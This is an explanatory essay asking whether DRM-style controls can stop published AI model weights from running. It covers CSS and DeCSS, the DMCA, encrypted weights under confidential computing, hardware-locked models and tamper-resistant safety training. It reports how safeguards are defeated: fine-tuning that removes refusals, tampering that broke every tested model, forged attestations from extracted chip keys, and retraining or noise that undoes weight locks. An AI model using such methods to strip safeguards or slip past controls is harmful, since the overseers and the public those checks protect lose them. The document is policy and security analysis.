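# Why blocking computation on public weights differs from protecting encrypted content

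## How a protected film and a published model reach the machine that runs them

Digital rights management (DRM) techniques let the owner of a film, song, book or game keep some control over it after a copy has reached the customer. The owner encrypts the work, scrambling it so that it can be read only with the right key, and gives the key only to devices or software that enforce the owner's terms. The music and film industries pressed for DRM in the 1990s, and streaming services, e-book sellers and game console makers still use it.

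Several AI developers publish their models, so anyone can download one and run it on their own computer. Some of these models are now good enough at tasks such as breaking into computer networks that people have begun to propose computers that would block them from running. DRM looks like a precedent because it is the best-known case of a machine built to stop its owner from doing something. One objection to the comparison is that a published model, unlike a protected film, arrives unencrypted. How much that matters depends on what happens to each file between its maker and the machine that uses it.

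### A film in a browser

Ross Anderson explains the basic idea of DRM in *Copyright and DRM*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*. The owner encrypts the film and supplies a licence separately. The licence states what the user may do and contains the film's key, encrypted under a second key unique to that user. The encrypted film is easy to copy, but the copier can't watch it without the film's key. A friend's licence doesn't help, because only the friend's own key can decrypt the film's key inside it.

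The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, maintains the interface through which browsers play protected films. W3C's *Encrypted Media Extensions* (2026) specifies how a web page and a browser exchange messages with a DRM system, but it does not define that system, which another company supplies.

A streaming service encrypts a film in advance but leaves the file's metadata readable, so a browser can find out which keys the film needs, though not the keys themselves. When a subscriber presses play, the browser gives this information to the web page, which passes it to the content decryption module, the component that will decrypt the film. The module generates a licence request, and the page sends it to the service's licence server, which can check whether the subscriber has paid. If the server approves the request, it returns a licence containing one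 or more keys and, usually, conditions on their use.

The module can now decrypt the film and send it to the screen, but only while the conditions hold. A key becomes unusable when its licence expires or when another requirement is no longer met, such as protection of the signal on its way to the display. When the session closes, the module must destroy every key it has not been explicitly instructed to store. The encrypted file may remain on the subscriber's disk, but it is as unreadable as it was before the request.

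W3C advises services to use a separate key for each policy they want to enforce, such as one key for each video resolution. A service can then let a laptop show the film in standard definition but withhold the key to the high-definition version, even if the laptop has downloaded both.

*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, by Biddle, England and colleagues at Microsoft, lists the requirements for a "classical DRM system". The customer must not be able to remove the encryption and pass the film on, or clone the player to run on another machine. The player must obey the licence, and nobody must be able to separate the rules from the film. These requirements are hard to guarantee because the device belongs to the customer, so device makers must accept obligations about how they build their players before they receive any keys.

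### A model on a home computer

A neural network is a long calculation with many constants. Its designers choose the order of the operations, called the architecture. Training sets the constants, called weights, by adjusting them repeatedly to improve the outputs. The architecture and weights together determine what the network computes. Anyone can download published weights, also called open weights, in readable form. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science guided by more than 100 experts, notes that most of these releases leave out the training code and data, though people often call the models open source. Without the code and data, a downloader can run and alter the model but could not rebuild it from scratch.

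Running a trained model to get outputs is called inference, and it consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. For example, a tiny layer with two inputs and two outputs might have a weight table with the rows (3, −1) and (0.5, 2). If the inputs are 2 and 1, the layer computes 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5 and 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 3. It then applies a simple fixed function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero, and passes the results to the next layer. A large language model does this with billions of weights. The program turns the user's text into numbers, runs them through the layers, and produces a score for every word or fragment of a word that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again.

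The file that holds the weights is similarly plain. Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for published models, documents a common format, safetensors, in *Crate safetensors*. The first eight bytes give the length of a header, which is readable text that lists each table of weights by name, with its number type, shape and position in the file. The rest of the file is the numbers themselves. An entry with 16-bit numbers and the shape 1 × 16 × 256, for example, describes a table of 4,096 numbers that fills 8,192 bytes. The header also has room for free-form notes, where a developer could write licence terms, but the format would not enforce them.

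The file also contains no program. *Safetensors*, a page from the project behind PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, presents this as the format's main security feature. An older format, pickle, allowed a downloaded file to run any code its author had put inside, and Hugging Face designed safetensors to prevent this. A side effect is that a safetensors file cannot include its own check on who opens it, so any check would have to be in the software or hardware that reads the file.

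One popular program of this kind is llama.cpp, which is free and runs language models. Its instructions give a single command that downloads a model from Hugging Face and starts it. According to the chip maker AMD's guide *What is llama.cpp?* (2026), the program works on a computer's central processor as well as on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI work. It can also split a model between the two when the GPU has too little memory. llama.cpp's *Inference of Meta's LLaMA model (and others) in pure C/C++* lists support for GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and the Chinese firm Moore Threads.

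A user downloads the model file from a website or gets a copy from someone who has it. The program reads the header, loads the numbers into memory, multiplies them with the user's input and prints the answer. It never requests a key, because the weights are unencrypted and any device can read them. Once the file is on the disk, the computer can stay offline permanently. Some developers attach conditions, as Meta does with its Llama models, but these are legal terms, and the file still opens for a person who ignores them.

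People also routinely change published models. The mildest change is converting them to another file format. llama.cpp uses the GGUF format and includes scripts that convert models from other formats into it.

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory. Eight billion weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but only 4 gigabytes at 4 bits each, which is small enough to fit on many laptops. Rounding the weights reduces accuracy somewhat. AMD lists options in llama.cpp from 8 bits per weight down to 1.5.

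Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional data, usually for a specific purpose such as legal drafting, medical notes or a language the developer neglected. It changes the model's weights and often its behaviour. Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of an older one, the teacher. The student has its own weights, and the teacher's weights stay the same.

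Users of a published model often want a version that differs from the release, and altered copies are common. Film has no close counterpart, because viewers mostly want the film as the studio made it.

### Why anyone would want to block a public model

When a developer keeps its weights private, customers send text to the developer's servers and get an answer back. The developer can watch for abuse, filter requests, ban a user, fix a weakness for everyone at once or withdraw the model. It permanently loses all of these options when the weights become public, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

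One safeguard does come with the weights, because developers train models to decline harmful requests and that training is part of the numbers in the file. But anyone who has the weights can retrain them. Researchers have tried to make models resist this, but the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo their techniques. Filtering harmful subjects out of the original training data seems to withstand retraining better. The safeguards that developers now rely on, though, are easy to remove, and only one person has to do it, because that person can share the altered model with everyone else.

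A published model also cannot be recalled. A website can delete its copy, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a real obstacle to casual misuse, but copies on private disks and other sites remain. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer can open a closed model at any time but nobody can close an open one. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that publishes the GLM models. Z.AI has a commercial interest in open release, which gives the admission some weight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that the risks cross borders, and it calls for tools to trace harmful models already in circulation because prevention alone will not be enough.

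How urgent this is depends on what public models can do, which AISI measured for cyberattacks in mid-2026. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. On longer attacks against simulated company networks, it matched Opus 4.5, from the previous November. It therefore lagged the closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for the open models from 2025 that AISI had tested. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI treats the network results as the weaker evidence. It also warns against extending the findings to other fields. Still, the models' safeguards barely hindered the testers, and the lag suggests that public models may match the cyberattack abilities of the best closed models within a year.

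Anyone designing a block would also have to consider the people who use published models for good purposes. Tse and colleagues include hospitals or firms that must keep data on their premises, researchers who need to look inside a model, security teams that want to run one on their own systems, and speakers of languages that the big companies serve badly. Many of these people use altered copies of the models.

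*What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes preventing graphics chips from loading any model that lacks a certificate showing it meets a safety standard. The essay suggests building the check into the driver software for Nvidia's chips, and perhaps applying it only to models above some level of dangerous capability.

### The argument that DRM is the wrong model

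The case against borrowing from DRM runs as follows.

1. DRM gets its hold from a secret, the decryption key, which the owner withholds until a device accepts the owner's terms.
2. Published weights contain no such secret. Whoever downloads them has everything needed to run the model.
3. A block on a published model must therefore do one of two things: recognise the model, or limit what machines may run.
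4. Recognition fails, because people can change the weights and still have a working model.
5. Limits on machines fail, because any general-purpose processor can do the arithmetic.

Therefore DRM-style control cannot reach published weights.

Each premise needs to be tested against the history of copy protection, the mathematics of neural networks or the record of attempts to make chips block certain computations. The first step is to clarify what each premise claims and where a critic could challenge it.

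Premises (1) and (2) generalise from the two journeys above. A critic could say that much of DRM's control comes from contracts with device makers rather than from the key. A critic could also say that (2) only describes current practice, since developers choose to publish weights unencrypted and might instead build some kind of lock into a model before releasing it.

Premise (3) is meant to cover every option, so missing one would leave a gap in the argument. The two options it lists correspond to a denylist and an allowlist. A denylist lets everything run except what the machine recognises as forbidden, so it works only as well as the machine can recognise forbidden things. An allowlist lets only approved things run. The certificate scheme for graphics chips is an allowlist for models, which, unlike a denylist, raises the question of who approves the millions of harmless programs and altered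 models that people run every day.

Much of (4) depends on what "change" and "working" mean. Function-preserving changes alter the weights but leave every output exactly the same. Quantization shifts the outputs slightly, and fine-tuning shifts them on purpose. A distilled model may share no weights with its teacher. A test of whether one model descends from another might detect descent after some of these changes but not others, and it would matter how much money and skill the undetected changes require.

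The word "any" makes premise (5) a strong claim about hardware. A small quantized model runs on a laptop, but Tse and colleagues observe that running and fine-tuning the largest published models takes substantial computing power and expertise. They expect misuse at that level to come mainly from well-resourced groups. The number of machines a block would have to cover may therefore depend on which model it is meant to stop and how quickly small models catch up with large ones.

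The word "cannot" in the conclusion sets a standard of perfect control, which DRM has never met for films. Biddle and colleagues assume that some users will always obtain any popular work in a form they can copy, yet studios still pay for protection. A critic could accept all five premises as statements about perfect control and still ask how useful an imperfect block would be.

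## What the holder of a decryption key controls

According to premise (1), DRM controls content through the decryption key. Modern ciphers are very good at keeping a message from an outsider who never gets the key. In DRM, though, the key has an obvious weakness as a barrier, because the customer who must be able to watch the film is also the person the studio expects to copy it.

Studios deal with this by giving the key to a device or program that plays the film but doesn't copy it. Seltzer (2010), in *The Imperfect Is the Enemy of the Good*, a law review article critical of DRM, points out that they must then guard both the film and the key. They also need the device's manufacturer to obey them rather than the customer who bought it.

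The key is much more useful for controlling manufacturers. Nobody can build a player for encrypted discs without keys, so manufacturers have to ask for them, and the studios can set conditions. For DVDs, those conditions lasted more than a decade after the keys stopped being secret.

### The DVD licence

When film studios began to consider digital discs in the early 1990s, they worried about copying because a digital copy is as good as the original. In 1996 they adopted the Content Scramble System (CSS), an encryption scheme from the electronics companies Matsushita and Toshiba. Judge Kaplan explains in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000), the main lawsuit over CSS, that a player needs three keys to unscramble a film. Two are on the disc. The third, the player key, is in the player and gives access to the other two.

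Hundreds of manufacturers got player keys by signing a licence. They paid an administrative fee but no royalties, so the main burden was the licence's conditions. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit wrote that manufacturers had to keep the player keys confidential and stop the disc drive from sending the film's data to a recorder. Seltzer adds that players had to reject discs from other regions and prevent viewers from skipping promotional material. Copyright law required none of these conditions. According to *Content Scramble System (CSS)*, a page from DVD CCA, the association that grants the licences, a company needs a licence even to receive a CSS chip.

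These conditions would have achieved little if buyers could switch them off. Owners of many early players could disable the region lock with a few presses on the remote control. The licences therefore contained robustness rules, which require manufacturers to build products that resist changes by their owners. Seltzer reviewed the licences for various DRM systems and found nearly identical rules in all of them. Under these rules, the protected parts of a device may not have switches, buttons or circuit connections that can be cut, and manufacturers must keep out debuggers, the tools programmers use to inspect a running program.

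Some of the rules were impossible to satisfy. *Inside the DVD Procedural Specifications*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, quotes a rule requiring makers of software players to be reasonably certain that debuggers and similar tools "cannot" defeat the protection. The post argues that no such player can exist, because these tools can reveal the workings of any program. Companies sold software players anyway, so the rule probably did more to give the licensor grounds for complaint than to keep the keys safe.

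Marks and Turnbull (1999), in *Technical Protection Measures*, explain why the studios needed such agreements. The two lawyers took part in the negotiations, Marks for the media company Time Warner and Turnbull for Matsushita. They argue that a studio can't impose copy protection alone, because a film won't play if existing devices can't handle the protection measure, and the measure protects nothing if devices ignore it. Manufacturers must therefore cooperate, either by law or by agreement.

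CDs have carried unencrypted music since the early 1980s, so companies could build new products around them without asking the record labels. MP3 players appeared in the late 1990s, and a small start-up made the Squeezebox, which plays a computer's music collection through a home stereo. DVDs are encrypted, and DVD players offered much the same features in 2010 as in 1997. Seltzer attributes this to the encryption and the law behind it. The comparison is imperfect because films take up far more storage and people replay songs more often. But she notes that inventors also developed many uses for television broadcasts, which were unencrypted, so lack of interest in video can't be the whole explanation.

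### How the keys got out

In September 1999, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, Jon Johansen, and two people he had met online took apart a licensed software player and recovered its keys and the CSS method. They wrote DeCSS, a program that turns a DVD into an unprotected file of practically the same quality. Within months, hundreds of websites were offering it.

CSS was easy to break. US export rules discouraged strong encryption, so its keys were only 40 bits long, which gives about a trillion possibilities. According to *Copyright and DRM*, the design was so poor that the effective length was only 16 bits, or 65,536 possibilities. The robustness rules may also have provided a motive for breaking it. A promise that a player will resist changes by the user is hard to reconcile with Linux, a free operating system whose users can change any part of it. Linux had no licensed player at the time,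 and Johansen testified that he wanted to build a player for it. Kaplan did not believe this was his only purpose, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit found some support for his claim in the record.

Biddle and colleagues use CSS as their example of a system that is weak against "break once, break everywhere", meaning that whatever someone learns by breaking one device works on all devices of that type. In a strong system, each device has to be broken separately. They found that most commercial DRM was weak in this sense.

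Under their three assumptions about copying, though, one broken device is enough to release a film to everyone, even if the system is strong. They assume that some users will always obtain a widely distributed work in a form they can copy, that people will copy it if they can and it interests them, and that fast connections link these people. They conclude that the speed of sharing can matter more than the quality of the DRM. Even a sophisticated system would be useless if copies reached every interested person instantly, while a weak one would work well if people shared only within small isolated groups.

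Kaplan compared the release of DeCSS to a newspaper printing the combination of a bank vault. Anyone could then find the keys for free, so manufacturers no longer had a technical reason to sign CSS licences, but they kept signing because they had a legal one. DVD CCA was still collecting licence fees in 2011, when it cut them by half, and it later announced a permanent injunction against a maker of video servers that had knowingly violated the licence.

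### The law behind the key

Copyright alone gave copyright owners little control over devices. Seltzer describes two US cases in which console makers tried to use it to get that control. Sony failed to stop a company from selling software that played PlayStation games on a personal computer, and Sega failed to keep independent games off its consoles.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 changed this by adding section 1201 to US copyright law. The section, reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, forbids anyone to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. It also bans making or distributing tools designed mainly for circumvention. Marks and Turnbull defend the ban on tools on practical grounds. They argue that people break protection in private, where nobody can or should monitor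 them, and that most would never do the work themselves but might happily use a tool someone else made.

Under the statute, a measure "effectively" controls access to a work if, in normal operation, it requires some information or process, applied with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access. The encryption doesn't have to be strong. Eight studios sued Eric Corley, the publisher of a hacker magazine, after he posted DeCSS on his website. The defence argued that CSS's 40-bit cipher was too weak to control anything effectively. Judge Kaplan rejected this argument and held that CSS qualified because it required three keys. He observed that the defence's reading would limit the law's protection to measures that nobody could break.

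Corley's side also argued that a person who buys a DVD has the copyright owner's authority to watch it, and may therefore decrypt it on any machine. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit disagreed, because authority to view a film does not include authority to decrypt it.

Together, the two rulings mean that a company that wants to sell DVD players can lawfully decrypt discs only with the owner's authority, which it can get only by accepting the DVD licence. The licence's robustness rules are terms of a private contract, but they bind even companies that would prefer not to sign, almost as if Congress had passed them. The rules have this force only if the discs are encrypted, though the encryption can be weak.

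The law was less effective against people who didn't need to sell anything openly. By July 2000, Corley's website linked to nearly 500 sites that claimed to offer DeCSS. Norway prosecuted Johansen, but he won on appeal in 2003. Seltzer concludes that section 1201 deters mainstream developers, while people who care little about the law have already found ways around the encryption.

### New keys after a break

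An owner whose keys have leaked can also issue new ones. Pay-television operators had the most practice at this. Their subscribers had smartcards containing keys, and pirates sold copies. By mid-1995, the British satellite broadcaster Sky was losing 5% of its revenue to the pirates, according to *Copyright and DRM*. Replacing the cards cost several dollars per subscriber, so operators did not want to do it more than once a year. They needed a way to cut off a copied card by broadcasting messages to all the others.

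One system, Eurocrypt, arranged its keys in a tree. Suppose eight cards all hold the master key to the broadcasts. Cards 1 to 4 share a group key, and cards 5 to 8 share another. Within the first group, cards 1 and 2 share a pair key, and cards 3 and 4 share another. Each card also has its own key.

If pirates copy card 2, the operator has to replace the three shared keys that card 2 holds: the master key, its group key and its pair key. The operator first sends the new master key encrypted under the group key of cards 5 to 8, a key card 2 doesn't have. It then sends cards 3 and 4 a new group key, encrypted under their pair key, and sends card 1 a new pair key, encrypted under card 1's own key. Two more messages give cards 1, 3 and 4 the remaining new keys, for a total of five. Doubling the number of cards adds only two messages, so an operator with ten million subscribers needs fewer than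 fifty.

Software makes renewal easier still. Microsoft put the key handling of its Windows Media system into a separate component, which it replaced through ordinary updates after someone broke the protection. The studios couldn't do this with the DVD. Kaplan noted that replacing CSS might have made the players already in people's homes obsolete. The studios got a new system, AACS, when Blu-ray discs arrived, but those discs needed new players anyway.

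Renewing keys does not protect material that has already been decrypted and copied. A pirate who recorded last week's football match can keep watching it after the operator cancels the card, but can't use that card to decrypt next week's match, which will use new keys. Renewal therefore works only if the owner has a steady supply of new material that people want.

### The same levers on a readable file

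The owner of an encrypted film can refuse chip and software makers a licence to the decryption key unless they accept robustness rules, which require their products to resist tampering. A developer that wants those makers to block a model it has already published cannot demand such rules in return for a key, because no key is needed to run the model. For example, llama.cpp runs published models, and its programmers needed no key from Meta or anyone else to write it.

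Published weights are like the music CD in this respect. Marks and Turnbull, lawyers who helped negotiate copy protection, observe that record companies could not start encrypting CDs because existing players would be unable to play them. They add that technology cannot retroactively protect content already on the market without protection. Both lawyers favoured strong protection, which makes their concession more convincing.

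A DRM system for public weights cannot do any of the four tasks that Biddle and colleagues give it. The weights have no encryption for the customer to remove, any suitable program can run them, and nothing makes the customer obey the licence. The developer also cannot keep its rules attached to the weights, because anyone can delete the rules from the file's header.

PDFs are a small precedent for putting rules in a readable file. An author can mark a document "do not print", and Adobe's reader will grey out the print button. The free reader xpdf also respects the mark, but its source code is public, and Seltzer reports that users could make it ignore the mark by removing a five-line check. The mark works as a request, which is sometimes all an author wants. A similar mark on a model's weights would not much hinder someone who had chosen the model for an attack.

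Section 1201 doesn't help either. The courts accepted a very weak lock, but the statute still requires that a person apply some information or process, with the owner's authority, to gain access. Opening a published weights file requires neither. The statute might apply if, before release, a developer lightly scrambled its weights and licensed the programs that read them. The developer would also have to show that a table of trained numbers is a copyrighted work. Legislators could write a different law that banned products from running certain models. That law wouldn't depend on a key, but it would need a way to identify the models it covered, which is the difficulty in premise (3).

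The developer can renew protection by encrypting its next model, but the old file will go on working. DRM cannot recall a leaked film either, but a studio that loses one film still has the rest of its catalogue and next year's releases to protect. For someone worried about what a particular model can do, protecting later models doesn't help, because that model's file is already out.

Encrypted content and public weights also differ in how soon users can copy them. In 2002, Biddle and colleagues estimated that existing DRM systems usually protected content for months to years, though mostly content that few people wanted. A film can earn much of its money in that time. Their first assumption was that some users will have a copyable version, and every user of a published model has one on the day of release.

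A developer might still gain leverage over published weights by offering chip makers the keys to a new and much better model on condition that their chips block certain older public ones. The studios got their terms in roughly this way, by withholding films that manufacturers wanted their players to show. Premise (1) does not rule this out, because the leverage would come from the new model's key.

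It would take a lot of market power, however. The eight studios in the CSS case produced and distributed most of the films on DVD, so a manufacturer could hardly do without them. AI developers compete with one another, and some of them release capable models openly. A chip maker that turned down the offer could sell to everyone who wanted to keep using those open models. The offer would also be less attractive than the DVD licence. That licence let a device play films it could not play before, whereas this one would also remove something the device could already do. Biddle and colleagues expected buyers to avoid devices similarly limited by detectors for marked content.

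### Control without a secret in the file

A critic could object that much of today's copy protection doesn't depend on encrypted files, and that some of it depends on convenience instead. Apple began selling music without DRM once its store dominated the market, and Seltzer notes that it still kept its technological hold on customers. Biddle and colleagues had predicted that sellers would have to compete with illegal copies on price and convenience, and that many would earn more by selling unprotected files. Streaming services have since made paying easier than copying for many people.

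Software companies went further and moved part or all of their programs onto their own servers, so the customer never has a complete copy. *Copyright and DRM* describes this as the arrangement the industry has converged on. The AI equivalent is keeping the weights private, which is no longer possible once a developer publishes them.

Even after weights are published, many people will use a company's hosted model because it is faster or better than what they could run at home. Convenience like this can be enough for a seller of films or music, who needs to persuade only most customers. But a block on computation has to stop the few people who want the public model because nobody is watching how they use it, and they will put up with some inconvenience. This part of the objection is therefore correct about selling films and music, but it only slightly weakens the argument about weights.

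Closed devices are a bigger challenge to premise (1). Game consoles and iPhones run only signed code. A signature is a number that the manufacturer computes from a program with a secret signing key. The device checks the signature with a matching public key, which anyone may know, and won't run the program if the check fails. The program itself can be completely readable. The signing key never leaves the manufacturer, so neither the file nor the customer's device needs to contain a secret. Premise (1) is therefore false as a statement about all copy protection.

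This method isn't specific to games. A closed device could refuse to load any weights file that lacked an approved signature, even if the file were unencrypted and millions of people had copies. The device has to do the checking, because weights, like films, can't check anything. Biddle and colleagues thought it easier to tie a program to one machine than to protect a film, because the program can check the machine it is on and there is no secret to hide. But they noted in 2002 that people had broken every such system companies had tried for programs.

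Buyers have also accepted closed devices in return for a lower price. According to *Copyright and DRM*, the games market moved to hardware protection in the late 1980s, after hobbyists had repeatedly stripped the checks out of software for ordinary computers. Manufacturers sold the consoles cheaply and made their money on the games, and buyers could still own a separate computer that ran anything. When Microsoft, Intel and others tried to build DRM into the PC in the early 2000s, they failed for business and technical reasons. Corporate customers in particular disliked being locked in.

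Premise (1) should therefore cover only machines whose owners decide what they run. On those machines, DRM controls content through a key that the content owner can withhold, together with the licences and law attached to that key. Published weights offer no such means of control. On a closed machine, the manufacturer decides what runs and can block readable files too. The restricted premise still supports the rest of the argument, but more now depends on premise (5), because a block on published weights could succeed without any secret if enough of the machines able to run them were closed.

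## Locks that must be fitted before weights are released

According to premise (2), published weights contain no secret. This is true of the files on Hugging Face only because their developers released them unencrypted. A developer can encrypt its next model before sending it to anyone and withhold the key, as a studio does with a film. It can also use several other kinds of lock.

### Encrypted weights on a customer's servers

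Some customers want a private model but insist on running it on machines they control, such as a cloud within their country's borders. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, writes that once the weights leave the developer's servers, the developer has no technical way to enforce the contract.

Encryption protects the weights in transit and on the customer's disk, but the computer has to decrypt them to run the model. In theory, homomorphic encryption avoids this by letting a computer calculate with encrypted numbers. Anthropic considers it too immature for AI at scale. Cheng (2025) puts the overhead at around 1,000 times in *OML*, a talk on models that people can download but use only with the owner's permission. Computation is slow even when only the user's input is encrypted. In *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model*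 (2026), a single example took 1.86 hours on a data-centre GPU.

The practical alternative is confidential computing, in which a processor decrypts data only inside a protected region that even the machine's administrator cannot read. The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed statement about its hardware and the software it is running. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the developer ships encrypted weights, and a key service releases the key only to a program whose attestation matches the developer's policy. The customer can still switch the machine off, but should never see the weights.

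In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released an open standard for this arrangement, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, told Pogorelec that existing products protect the customer from the model, while "WCM protects the model from the customer." DRM likewise aims to protect content from the customer.

Siddique explains the procedure in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (2026). The developer first writes a manifest, which identifies the weights and lists the programs that may run them. Each program is listed by its measurement, a cryptographic fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. The developer and the custodian, who operates the key service, then sign the manifest.

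When the customer starts the program, the program asks the key service (the broker) for a challenge, which is a single-use value. The chip then signs an attestation that covers the challenge, the program's measurement and a temporary public key made for this launch. Each launch gets a new challenge, so an old attestation can't be reused. If the policy requires a GPU, the GPU must supply evidence too.

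The broker checks that the signatures trace back to keys it trusts, that nobody has revoked them, that the evidence is fresh and that the manifest lists the measurement. If every check passes, the broker encrypts the weights' key under the temporary public key, so that only the program that made the request can open it. A person who passes along another machine's valid attestation receives a key they can't read. The program must also renew its permission at set intervals. If it doesn't, it must stop answering and wipe the key, much as a browser's decryption module can no longer use a film's key when the licence expires.

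OPAQUE says it has run this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud companies. The public demo, by contrast, runs the broker and the customer's program together in one ordinary process, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. When Siddique ran it, the broker released the key for the approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. The test suite passes all 91 checks, but it uses synthetic certificates and skips the cryptographic verification of GPUs. Siddique calls it a self-test rather than an independent certification. It is good evidence that the rules work as written, but it provides no evidence that a particular chip keeps the weights secret.

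A matching measurement also proves only that the program is the approved one. If that program has a function for exporting the weights, the customer can use it.

Confidential computing slows models only slightly. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. A model with 229 billion weights lost about 1.5% of its speed on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. With badly configured software, the loss was 30 to 40%. Asad and Grunseid both work for a confidential computing company, and they did not test whether the protection is secure.

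### Attacks on the chip

NVIDIA states that its design does not cover physical attacks or side channels, which leak information through signals such as timing. This is a large exception for a developer worried about its own customers, who may have physical access to the chip.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the signing keys of a fully updated Intel server. They used the keys to forge attestations, and could then pass NVIDIA's check while running AI work with no protection. Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the underlying weakness in current processors with an update. Intel and AMD both consider such physical attacks out of scope, so users must trust whoever houses the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted the root signing secret from AMD's first processors of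 this type.

A broker cannot detect a forgery signed with a stolen key, because the signature is as valid as any other. The broker would then send the attacker the key to the weights, and the attacker could decrypt the file and post it online. As with films, one successful attack anywhere is enough to make the content public.

Some services accept only processors they know to be in secure buildings. A film studio can't require this of people watching at home, but an AI developer might be able to require it of its customers, because a very large model needs expensive servers and may go to only a few customers.

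A lock that keeps the weights encrypted preserves the developer's control, but it removes most of what people want from open weights. Researchers can't inspect the weights, and hobbyists can't convert them for llama.cpp or run them on a laptop.

### Weights tied to particular hardware

A different approach changes the weights so that they work properly only on certain hardware. Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) tested two versions in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*. Soft locks make a model slow or inaccurate on the wrong machine, and hard locks make it useless there.

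One soft lock resists quantization, which many devices need to run a model efficiently. The researchers fine-tuned models to work in one number format and fail in another. The training minimises

L(allowed) + λ(ε − L(forbidden))²

where L is the model's error in each format, ε is the error the researchers want in the forbidden format, and λ sets how much the second term counts. They set ε to 5. On the usual error measure, guessing evenly among ten categories scores about 2.3, so the training pushes the forbidden version to be worse than guessing.

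A small image classifier locked in this way was right 90% of the time with 16-bit numbers and 28% of the time after conversion to 8-bit integers. The lock failed when the allowed and blocked formats were both 8-bit, cutting accuracy to 47% even in the allowed format. A similar lock targets pruning, which sets some weights to zero to reduce computation. With this lock, pruning a quarter of the weights cut accuracy on a ten-category test from 93% to 10%, the same as guessing.

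A soft lock suits open release better than encryption does, because anyone can still read and run the file. It could keep a large model off small machines for a while. But a user can imitate the allowed format on the wrong hardware, though this roughly halved the speed of a language model with 2.7 billion weights. Retraining can also weaken the lock. Models locked against the removal of half their weights recovered most of their accuracy after about five passes through the training data, although models locked against the removal of fewer weights did not fully recover. In some cases, just adding random noise to the weights restored much of the performance.

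The hard locks scramble the weights with a key derived from the hardware. One such key comes from the number of clock cycles a GPU takes to do a fixed series of additions. On the test model, the scrambled weights scored 10%, and the right key restored the original 95.4%. Unscrambling took at most 2.7 seconds each time the model loaded and added no delay afterwards.

The clock-cycle key has at most 20 bits, which allows about a million possible values. Trying them all would take under four days on one processor at the measured 0.3 seconds per guess for the simplest scrambling method. Larger models would take longer, especially with scrambling methods that force the attacker to run the model to check each guess. A key derived from tiny physical differences between memory chips could be far too long to guess. But Clifford and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't have the authorised hardware,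 and two of the graphics cards they tested, the RTX 3090 and the RTX A6000, gave the same clock-cycle key. They also say that none of their locks provides security on its own against a knowledgeable attacker.

Later designs put a secret key in the chip. *LLA* (2025) adds small locking circuits to an AI chip and alters the weights to match, so that a wrong key ruins the outputs. The circuits add negligible overhead, but chip makers would have to build them, and the studios also struggled to get manufacturers to cooperate. According to *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026), researchers have attacked HPNN, an earlier design of this type, by recovering information about its key from the locked weights and the model's answers, without reading the key from the device.

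Fine-tuning is another difficulty because it changes the weights a lock depends on. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) finds that earlier locks degrade when customers update their models. It proposes keeping a small set of important weights inside a protected region and confining all authorised updates to those weights. The most drastic option in *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) is to build the weights permanently into the silicon, so the customer receives a chip rather than a file.

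### Safeguards trained to survive fine-tuning

A developer could also leave the file readable and try to make the model safe to release. Dozens of research teams have proposed training methods meant to make refusals survive fine-tuning.

Researchers usually measure these defences by how many fine-tuning steps they withstand, where each step adjusts the weights once after a batch of examples. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *TamperBench* that inventors often report their defences withstanding thousands or tens of thousands of hostile steps, while outside testers have found that the best hold for only several hundred.

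To compare models fairly, Hossain and colleagues subjected 21 of them to nine kinds of tampering, with 40 trials of each kind to find the most damaging settings. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were. They counted only altered models that kept at least 90% of their original score on a general knowledge test, because an incompetent model poses little threat even if it complies. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one form of tampering. The 21 included five versions of a Llama model with special defences, all obtained from the defences' inventors.

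The best result comes from stopping the model from learning the dangerous material at all. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats from the training data. Their stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training text. The models did as well on unrelated subjects as models trained on unfiltered data.

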